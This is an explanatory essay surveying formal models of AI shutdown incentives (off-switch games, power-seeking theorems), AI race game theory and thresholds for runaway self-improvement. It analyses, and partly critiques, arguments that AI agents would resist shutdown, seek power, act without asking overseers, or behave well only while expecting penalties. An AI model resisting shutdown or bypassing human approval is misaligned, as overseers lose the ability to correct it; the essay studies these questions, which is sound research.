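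Giving the human more information can have the same effect. In a second example, the operating system is equally likely to be any of three versions, and there are two types of code, A and B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI's best policy is always to wait. The person agrees only on version 2.0, and the average is 1. If the person can see the whole number, always waiting would raise the average to 7/6, because the person would also agree on version 1.1. But the AI does better still by running type A without asking and asking only about type B. This raises the average to 8/6, because the person would refuse all code on version 1.0, where running type A gains 1.

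Garber and colleagues built these examples to prove that such reversals are possible, and leave open how often they happen in practice. The examples have only one round and assume that only the payoffs matter. A person who cares about staying in control for its own sake, or who suspects that the AI has the wrong payoffs, might reasonably prefer an average payoff of 1 with an AI that always waits over an average of 1.75 with one that doesn't.

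The original game still refutes the claim that every goal-directed agent will resist shutdown, because it shows that such an agent can have a reason to leave its off switch alone even if nobody has programmed it to obey. The later variants show how much that reason depends on human accuracy, correct beliefs, shared information, and the agent having no other way to learn. None of these models describes how today's language models make decisions. Developers don't give language models a list of possible human preferences with a probability for each and a procedure for choosing the action with the highest average value. A designer could use the game as a specification for a different kind of AI, but researchers have to test a trained network to find out whether it accepts shutdown.

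### Why most reward functions favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) approaches shutdown by examining what would be best under most of the goals an agent could have, rather than giving it a particular goal.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It has states, actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward t steps away worth γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward.

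Suppose an agent has two options. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three other final states and stay there. If the discount factor γ is close to 1, the agent cares almost entirely about the long run, so the optimal policy leads to whichever of the four final states has the highest reward.

If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best one time in four, and staying on is best the other three.

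This result doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. If shutdown has a reward of 10 and the other three outcomes have rewards of 5, 2 and 0, shutdown is best. Swapping the 10 with each of the other numbers in turn gives three new reward functions, and staying on is best under all of them. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four final states, six give the 10 to shutdown and 18 give it to another outcome. The proportion is the same for any four different numbers.

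Turner and colleagues prove a more general version of this symmetry argument. Roughly, if one branch's long-run possibilities include a copy of another's, then at least half of the ways to rearrange any set of rewards favour the larger branch or leave the two tied. Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave, so it is usually the smaller branch.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well it could do from there. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two outcomes can expect 2/3, and one with three to choose from can expect 3/4. Keeping options open increases power in this sense.

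Seeking power isn't always optimal. In an example from the paper's appendix, one route gives access to three outcomes, and the other gives quicker access to two of them. The first route leads to more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour unless the outcome that only it can reach is the best one.

### What the count depends on

The figure of three in four depends on several choices by the modeller, starting with how far ahead the agent looks. If γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state and ignores the three outcomes beyond the junction, so with independent rewards it is equally likely to choose either branch.

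Another is how the modeller divides the world into outcomes. Suppose the agent can choose among three ways to shut down, perhaps after finishing one of three jobs, and the rewards distinguish between them. There are now six final states, and shutdown is best half the time. The mathematics does not determine whether shutdown should count as one outcome or as many.

The argument also gives every arrangement of the rewards equal weight, but developers choose rewards deliberately and can give a high one for shutting down on request. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but suspect that avoiding bad incentives to seek power may still be hard. They also say that learned policies are rarely optimal and that they have not proved superintelligent AI would seek power.

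### Decisions without optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to tend to seek power. The paper instead assumes that the agent's way of making decisions is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings, such as the value it gives to each outcome, can change what it chooses.

Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach an apple or a cherry. Suppose that whenever a setting makes a decision procedure choose death, swapping the values of death and the apple makes it choose the apple, and swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry. Then each setting that leads to death has two counterparts that lead to survival, so at least two thirds of the settings lead to survival. The argument doesn't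 require the procedure to find the best action, so it covers many kinds of imperfect agent. It fails for a procedure that chooses death whatever its settings.

The theorem is broader than its title suggests. Turner and Tadepalli point out that it also covers an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random, and so survives two times in three. It covers another agent whose setting is a number from 1 to 6 and which dies only if the number is 1. Few people would say that either agent seeks power. The theorem is about how many settings lead an agent to keep its options open, and it holds regardless of why the agent does so.

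Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to training by treating the reward function as a setting and the trained network as the result. They speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because developers want to train systems for many tasks. But if developers can train a system towards many goals, they may also be able to train it towards one of the minority of goals that allow shutdown. Predicting the result requires knowing which settings developers choose and how those settings affect the trained network.

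### Reward and the trained network

The original theorem differs most from present-day AI in what "reward" means. In a Markov decision process, the reward function defines success, and the optimal policy is the one that earns the most reward. In training, the reward only determines how the algorithm adjusts the network. The network may learn to give polite answers because polite answers scored well, without representing the score or trying to increase it.

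Turner made this argument in 2022, and his paper with Tadepalli mentions it in a footnote. The fact that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown therefore doesn't show that a network trained on one of them will try to avoid it. Showing that also requires an account of what the network learns. Some networks may learn to reason about reward and pursue it, and small models of training such as *Physics of RL* can be used to study when this would happen.

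Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to supply the missing step in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which may differ from the reward the developers used. They consider all the goals that would have produced the same behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit this training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

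Krakovna and Kramar imagine that the agent then enters a new situation, in which it can shut down or go on to states it never visited in training. Its behaviour in training doesn't depend on how it values these states, so swapping their values gives a new goal that fits the training just as well. If there are n states that the agent could reach and keep returning to, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This is three quarters when n is 3 and 99% when n is 99.

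They turn this share into a probability by assuming that the agent is equally likely to learn any of the compatible goals. They list this as a simplifying assumption, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all, that it cares enough about the distant future, and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

Equal probability is the least plausible of these, because it treats what the agent learned in training as irrelevant to how it values new states. Networks are useful because they apply what they have learned to new inputs. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from about 1,000 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that give the right answers to those 1,000 problems give wrong answers to most of the others. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly fail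 on new problems, but in practice networks can learn to solve them. The agent in CoinRun also learned a simple goal that fitted its training rather than a random one, though not the goal its developers intended.

Networks can therefore learn the wrong goal, as Krakovna and Kramar say, but counting the possible goals doesn't show how likely a network is to learn a particular one. An agent that often shut down on request in training might or might not keep doing so in new situations, and researchers can find out by training agents and testing them.

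### Turner's reassessment

Turner now rejects the way people have used these theorems in arguments about AI risk. He has said that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving the theorems because he mistakenly thought that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. He also uses his two papers as examples of irrelevant counting arguments, and has added warnings to the first. He worries that people have based policy proposals on arguments of this kind. He hasn't found an error in the proofs, and he still thinks the paper with Tadepalli is informative about agents that choose actions for their consequences.

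His rejection is also limited to language models that have had ordinary pretraining and light training on human feedback. He argued that counting provides almost no evidence that such models will start to scheme against people. He set aside systems trained to act autonomously, and he remains worried about people who turn AI into agents and give them large projects. Developers now routinely train models to work as agents on long tasks, so this exception covers much of current practice. The counting argument is no better as evidence about these agents, but the assumption that they pursue goals is more plausible.

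*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) states this assumption separately. It first argues that highly capable networks will probably learn broad goals that conflict with what people want, and then that such goals would give them reasons to seek power. It adds that these networks would behave well as long as they expected people to penalise bad behaviour. Someone who accepts the second step can still reject the first, and the power-seeking theorems don't support the first.

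### What philosophers make of the theorems

The theorems formalize an older idea called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some things, such as survival and resources, are useful for so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue them. Other philosophers have since examined how much of his argument is sound.

Dmitri Gallow found that rationality gives agents with randomly chosen desires a slight bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and give them more options later. He concluded that these biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad doubts that the theorems of Turner, Tadepalli, Krakovna and Kramar support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

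Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it predicts much, partly because people often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. If an agent could gain either a large sum of money or a government's trust, the money would be more useful for some goals and the trust for others.

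The theorems show that an agent can resist shutdown without a human-like survival instinct. Resistance can follow from the structure of the agent's options, if the agent cares about the long run and shutdown would prevent most of what it could otherwise bring about. This answers the criticism that people who worry about power-seeking AI are merely projecting human drives onto machines. How likely a particular agent is to resist depends on its goals and on what it could gain. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour best when an agent has a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Such power would help with almost any goal, so an observer could judge that it would serve the agent better than the alternatives while knowing very little about what the agent wants.

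## Who sets the payoffs? Models of arms races and AI races

Researchers also use small models to study whether competition pushes the companies and governments that build AI to neglect safety. They borrowed much of this approach from the study of arms races, where the best-known model is a pair of equations by the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson. Richardson, a Quaker, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War.

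### Richardson's equations

Let x and y be the amounts of arms held by two hostile countries, X and Y.

rate of change of x = k·y − a·x + g

rate of change of y = l·x − b·y + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how strongly the burden of each country's own arms restrains it from arming further. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which make a country arm even against an unarmed rival.

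Suppose X acquires one extra unit of arms. The unit lasts 1/a years on average, and in that time Y responds with l/a units. Each of those lasts 1/b years and leads X to add k/b units. So one unit of X's arms eventually causes kl/(ab) more. This is a reproduction number, and the disturbance dies out if it is below 1:

ab > kl

The eigenvalues give the same condition. Their sum is −(a + b), so at least one is negative. Their product is ab − kl, so the other is also negative if ab > kl and positive if ab < kl.

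In the invented cases below, a and b are both 0.4 per year, g and h are both 10, and neither country has any arms at the start.

| Reactions | ab | kl | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.2, l = 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | Both countries level off at 50 |
| k = 0.5, l = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 | Both reach 172 after 10 years and 639 after 20, and keep growing |
| k = 0.5, l = 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | X levels off at 150 and Y at 100 |

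The last row shows that one country can end the race by reacting less, even if the other changes nothing. Adding a third country can restart it. If three countries each react to each of the others with a strength of 0.25, any two alone would be stable, but with all three, each country's combined reaction to its two rivals is 0.5, which is more than 0.4.

Richardson compared his model with the military spending of the two alliances that fought the First World War. Their spending grew roughly exponentially from 1908 to 1914, and he took this as support for the model. But the economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that spending would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry pushed it up whatever the rival did. The equations also don't specify what their terms stand for. The number a could represent the burden of arms, bureaucratic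 inertia, or the speed at which a country moves towards a planned force. Researchers can measure arms in money, warheads or shares of national income, and can keep trying combinations until one fits.

The model has done badly in tests. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries or alliances commonly said to be in arms races, and found that in most of them the two sides' spending was independent. According to Smith, India and Pakistan's spending from 1962 to 1997 gave more evidence of a stable action–reaction process, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. Anyone who had used the earlier data to judge whether that race was stable would have relied on a pattern that was about to change.

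Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", whereas game theorists study what people would do if they thought about their choices.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

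A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under three information conditions. Suppose first that no team knows any capabilities, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The price is an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These balance when

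s = μ/(e·n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

Now suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff is then less than s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to full safety if Δ is larger than e. If e is 1 and Δ is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

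In the remaining condition, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | No team knows any capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

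The race is safer when enmity (e) is lower and when ability matters more relative to cutting corners (a larger μ). Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. With μ = 2, e = 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60%.

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners than one that has to allow for every possibility. If teams already know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' makes the race safer in the second row and more dangerous in the last two.

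### Does more information really make a race more dangerous?

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A lead of d gives a chance of winning of 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is how decisive a lead is. If m is 6, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In the paper's main example, publishing everyone's capabilities increases the danger only if m is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners gains so little that rivals who learn they are close have less reason to do it, and rivals who learn they are far apart compete less.

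They also give historical examples. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. But the public launch of Sputnik, which revealed a close rival, sped up the race into space. These cases show both effects, but they are weak evidence for the model because they are few and were chosen to illustrate it.

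Armstrong's teams also choose their safety once and can't respond to what others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety research. Transparency helps in this model, because if firms can hide their progress for a while, one that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival notices, which makes it harder for both to keep to a safe pace. The two models therefore support opposite answers on whether AI companies should disclose what their unreleased systems can do, and choosing between them requires knowing whether companies can react to each other in time.

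A close race is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong's model with public information, but not always in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). In the latter model, two states learn about a technology over time and decide at each stage whether to deploy it or wait. If enmity is high and the trailing state has a real chance of winning by gambling, the danger falls when that state catches up. If enmity is moderate or the trailing state is far behind, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

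They also find that safer technology can increase the overall risk. In one numerical example, if the most powerful available version has more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster, there is an equilibrium in which neither state ever deploys it. If the chance is below about 17%, both states always deploy it. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely, although reducing it much further would make everyone safer.

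### When cutting corners counts as progress

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a different model, which suggests that regulation is sometimes a mistake. Developers who ignore safety move *s* times as fast as those who don't, but lose everything with probability *p*. When the prize is large and can be won soon, the other payoffs hardly matter.

Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it and get there s times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Both are better off safe if 1 is larger than s(1 − p), which means

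p > 1 − 1/s

What they will actually do is another matter, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Suppose a developer meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. If it is safe, it gets half a prize from the first and nothing from the second. If it is unsafe, it gets a whole prize from the first and half from the second, which is three times as much before allowing for speed and risk. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if

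p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two, developers cut corners even though they would all do better if nobody did, so regulation helps. Above 78%, developers are careful even without regulation. Han and colleagues call the range below 33% an "innovation zone", where regulation would reduce welfare.

But they measure welfare by the developers' average gains. The calculation leaves out people who would suffer from a disaster and get none of the prize, even in a version where the developers share the risk among themselves. Counting those people could make safety worth enforcing at a much lower p than 33%.

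Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and brought a higher immediate payoff, but raised their chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players made unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had just made one. There was also some evidence that falling behind encouraged unsafe moves. The players behaved more like Richardson's countries, which react to what the other side has, than like people calculating the expected loss from a setback.

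### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The earlier payoff table, in which each of two AI developers gains by skipping tests but both end up worse off if both skip them, is a prisoner's dilemma. The same four payoffs can describe two countries choosing whether to race or hold back. If a race might end in a disaster that hurts both countries, we can subtract the expected harm, D, from both countries' payoffs in every outcome where at least one of them races.

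| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1 − D, 4 − D |
| **A races** | 4 − D, 1 − D | 2 − D, 2 − D |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 − D by racing. Once D exceeds 1, holding back is better, and mutual restraint becomes a Nash equilibrium. If B races, A still does better by racing, because D lowers both payoffs equally, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium too. The game is then a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

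In a stag hunt, the better choice depends on how much each side trusts the other to hold back. Holding back gains D − 1 if the rival does the same and loses 1 if it doesn't, so it is better when the chance that the rival will hold back is above 1/D. That threshold is 80% if D is 1.25 and 25% if D is 4.

D is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its severity, measured on the same scale as the other payoffs. If the severity is 5, D exceeds 1 when the probability is above 20%; if the severity is 50, the probability only has to be above 2%. A company that counts only its own lost profits will use a much lower figure for severity than a government that counts its citizens' lives. Two analysts can therefore agree on the mathematics but model the same race as different games.

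Several analysts at the research organisation RAND have used the prisoner's dilemma, including Abraham, Kavner and Moon in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* and Root (2026) in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The best argument for racing is that a country can't stop its rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that if a catastrophe would harm everyone equally, that harm cancels out of the decision, however large it is. This happens in the right-hand column of the table, which is the only column that matters to a government certain its rival will race. Such a government may also believe that its own AI would be safer than the rival's, which is another reason to build it first.

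An AI race can be read as a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that if states fear a catastrophe more than losing to a rival, self-interest alone can lead each to prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and the obstacle is a lack of trust. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing increases the danger because it leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

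If so, D should be larger when both countries race. Suppose it is 1.5 with one racer and 3 with two. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −0.5 by holding back. Holding back is then better even against a racer, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar sequence in their more detailed model, where firms race when the risk of disaster is low, may race or pace themselves when it is intermediate, and pace themselves when it is high.

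The cancellation argument is correct if the rival will race regardless, but it can't establish that the rival will. If the rival would also stop, assuming that it won't produces the race that both sides wanted to avoid. The stag hunt reading holds only if the leaders making the decision think D is large enough, because a leader who thinks the danger is small is playing a prisoner's dilemma.

States can also change each other's payoffs. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that a leading state can sometimes persuade another to give up a dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries with it. This makes holding back more valuable without making anyone more afraid of disaster.

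### What recent conduct reveals

The fact that AI companies are racing doesn't show which of the two games they are in, because racing is the best reply to a racing rival in both. Public support for slowing down isn't much better evidence. In both games each side gains if the other holds back, so even a company that intends to race has a reason to call for restraint. Fudenberg and Koh note that when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down and let safety work catch up, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

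Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

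In the table, holding back while a rival races gives 1 − D, the worst payoff in either game. If rivals carried on at full speed, Anthropic's delay was the wrong choice in both games. Its payoffs may differ from those in the table. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and a company that expects to suffer from a stolen or badly behaved model may gain from a delay whatever its rivals do. Anthropic may also have hoped that others would follow, or that its example would help the case for regulation. Or the table may be too crude, since it offers only two choices, while a real developer can slow down for six weeks and then speed up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is ahead sometimes pauses until its rival catches up.

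The delay is good evidence against the claim that competition leaves developers no room to slow down. It can't show which of these explanations is right, or that Anthropic would accept a longer delay if it began to fall behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also says it wants to pace development. Outsiders would learn more from a matching delay by OpenAI than from that statement.

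The talks between the United States and China are harder to interpret. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards and Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), but they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen in November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" just after the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The US government also said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

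Both readings are consistent with all of this. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma may still talk, because talking requires them to give up little, and a country in a stag hunt may restrict chip exports because it doesn't yet trust its rival. Keeping humans involved in military decisions also leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they can, so it isn't the restraint shown in the table. A safety channel might still matter in a stag hunt by making each side more confident that the other will hold back.

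If a country or company knew that its rival had stopped racing, it would keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma but stop too in a stag hunt. Telling the two games apart would require observing this choice. Nobody has done so yet, partly because countries can't reliably check whether a rival has stopped.

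## Can the deciding number be measured? Thresholds for runaway self-improvement

A small lead in an AI race could become decisive if the leader's AI took over improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

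An older version of the threshold idea comes from John von Neumann, who began thinking in the late 1940s about machines that build other machines. He believed that machines below a critical size could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build ever more complex ones, and the process could become explosive (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*).

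Good's argument leaves out that each successor also faces a harder problem, because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements. If each improvement leads to another half as large, a first gain of 10 points is followed by gains of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. An explosion requires each improvement to lead to another at least as large.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, compared runaway self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Whether a chain reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago raised k to 1.0006 in a pile of graphite and uranium, and the reaction rate doubled about every two minutes, whereas it would have died out if k had been slightly below 1.

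Fermi's team could measure how close they were to the threshold before they crossed it. When k is below 1, each neutron from an outside source leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The team counted neutrons as they added layers to the pile, and worked out in advance which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. To do the same for AI, researchers would first have to decide what to count.

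### When ideas get harder to find

Economists have studied how quickly research gets harder. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated in 2020 that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s.

Eth and Davidson (2025) ask in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* whether AI could overcome this effect. They consider a future in which AI does all the research on AI software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The outcome depends on a returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

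If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes the same time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | The fifth doubling takes 64 years |
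| 1 | The same | Efficiency doubles every year |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | Efficiency becomes infinite after about nine years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | Efficiency becomes infinite after about two and a half years |

Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In later work with Tom Houlden, Davidson used a central estimate of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes the table's first and last rows. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability in these estimates is above 1, but their ranges also extend below it. According to the article, researchers have only very imperfect measures of both the effort put into software research and the resulting progress.

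The parameter r also leaves out bottlenecks. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, and having more researchers doesn't provide more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. They fitted two versions of their model to the same data and found that it can in the first, but mostly can't in the second, which allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

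Bottlenecks make a similar difference in models of the whole economy. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which growth becomes explosive once AI has automated 13% of tasks. That low figure depends on assuming that slow progress in tasks only people can do never holds back progress in other tasks. The economists who built the model say they believe such bottlenecks are important.

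Infinite efficiency is a sign that the equation leaves something out, in this case the time needed to turn an improvement into a working system that does better research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time for each pass through the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay. His variable x measures AI capability by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of tasks to a given standard. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps in x are equal percentage cuts in cost. The model has five other main quantities:

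- a is the proportional gain in research productivity from each unit of x, if nothing gets in the way.
- χ is the share of this gain, from 0 to 1, that survives testing, training and deployment.
- σ is the proportional rate at which research gets harder with each unit of x.
- τ is the delay before an improvement in AI speeds up research.
- v is the current speed of progress, in units of x per year.

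The full equation is

rate of change of x = (baseline productivity) × f(x) × e^Φ

Baseline productivity covers money, computing power and human effort. The function f(x) falls at a proportional rate σ as easy discoveries run out. Φ represents AI's help with research, which depends on the value of x τ years earlier and rises by χa for each unit of x.

Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, by an amount ξ. As long as ξ is small,

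rate of change of ξ = −vσ × (ξ now) + vχa × (ξ τ years ago)

The first term reduces the lead, because a laboratory that is ahead is working on harder problems. The second increases it, because better AI helps with the research. The second outweighs the first in the long run if

R_AI = χa/σ

is above 1. This is a reproduction number, like the one for malaria. Two METR researchers and seven other economists derived a closely related threshold in a paper that METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) introduces.

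To find how fast the lead grows, assume that it grows at a constant rate λ. The equation then becomes

λ + vσ = vσ × R_AI × e^(−λτ)

If R_AI is 1.2, vσ is 1 per year and the delay is half a year, λ is about 0.126 per year, and the lead takes about five and a half years to double. Without the delay, λ would be 0.2 and the lead would double in three and a half years.

If the laboratory makes progress ten times as fast, so that vσ is 10, λ rises only to about 0.30. However fast the research goes, λ can't exceed ln(R_AI)/τ, which is 0.36 in this example, because each round of improvement still takes half a year. A similar delay slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A small fraction of neutrons emerge seconds after an atom splits, which is why Fermi's reaction took minutes to double.

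The speed v doesn't appear in R_AI. A bigger budget speeds up both discoveries and the approach to harder problems, so it multiplies both terms in the equation for ξ by the same amount. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. A rich laboratory with an R_AI of 0.8 can advance quickly even though each improvement leads to a smaller one, and a poor laboratory with an R_AI of 1.2 can be past the threshold while its progress still looks slow.

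Acceleration isn't a reliable sign either. A laboratory with the numbers above and a constant baseline speeds up its progress by about 13% over a year. But a laboratory with an R_AI of exactly 1 could currently match that by raising its baseline productivity about a fifth a year, perhaps through more spending. No one could tell from the two progress curves alone which laboratory was past the threshold.

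### What crossing the threshold changes

In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as capability approaches a limit, so R_AI eventually falls below 1 and the runaway phase ends. His main scenarios start in 2026 and place artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to this limit and superintelligence four fifths of the way. He chose the baseline so that, without help from AI, AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly the date experts have predicted in surveys. Only the parameter *a* varies between the scenarios below. The highest values of R_AI follow from his formulas.

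| a | Highest R_AI | Years until AGI | Years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

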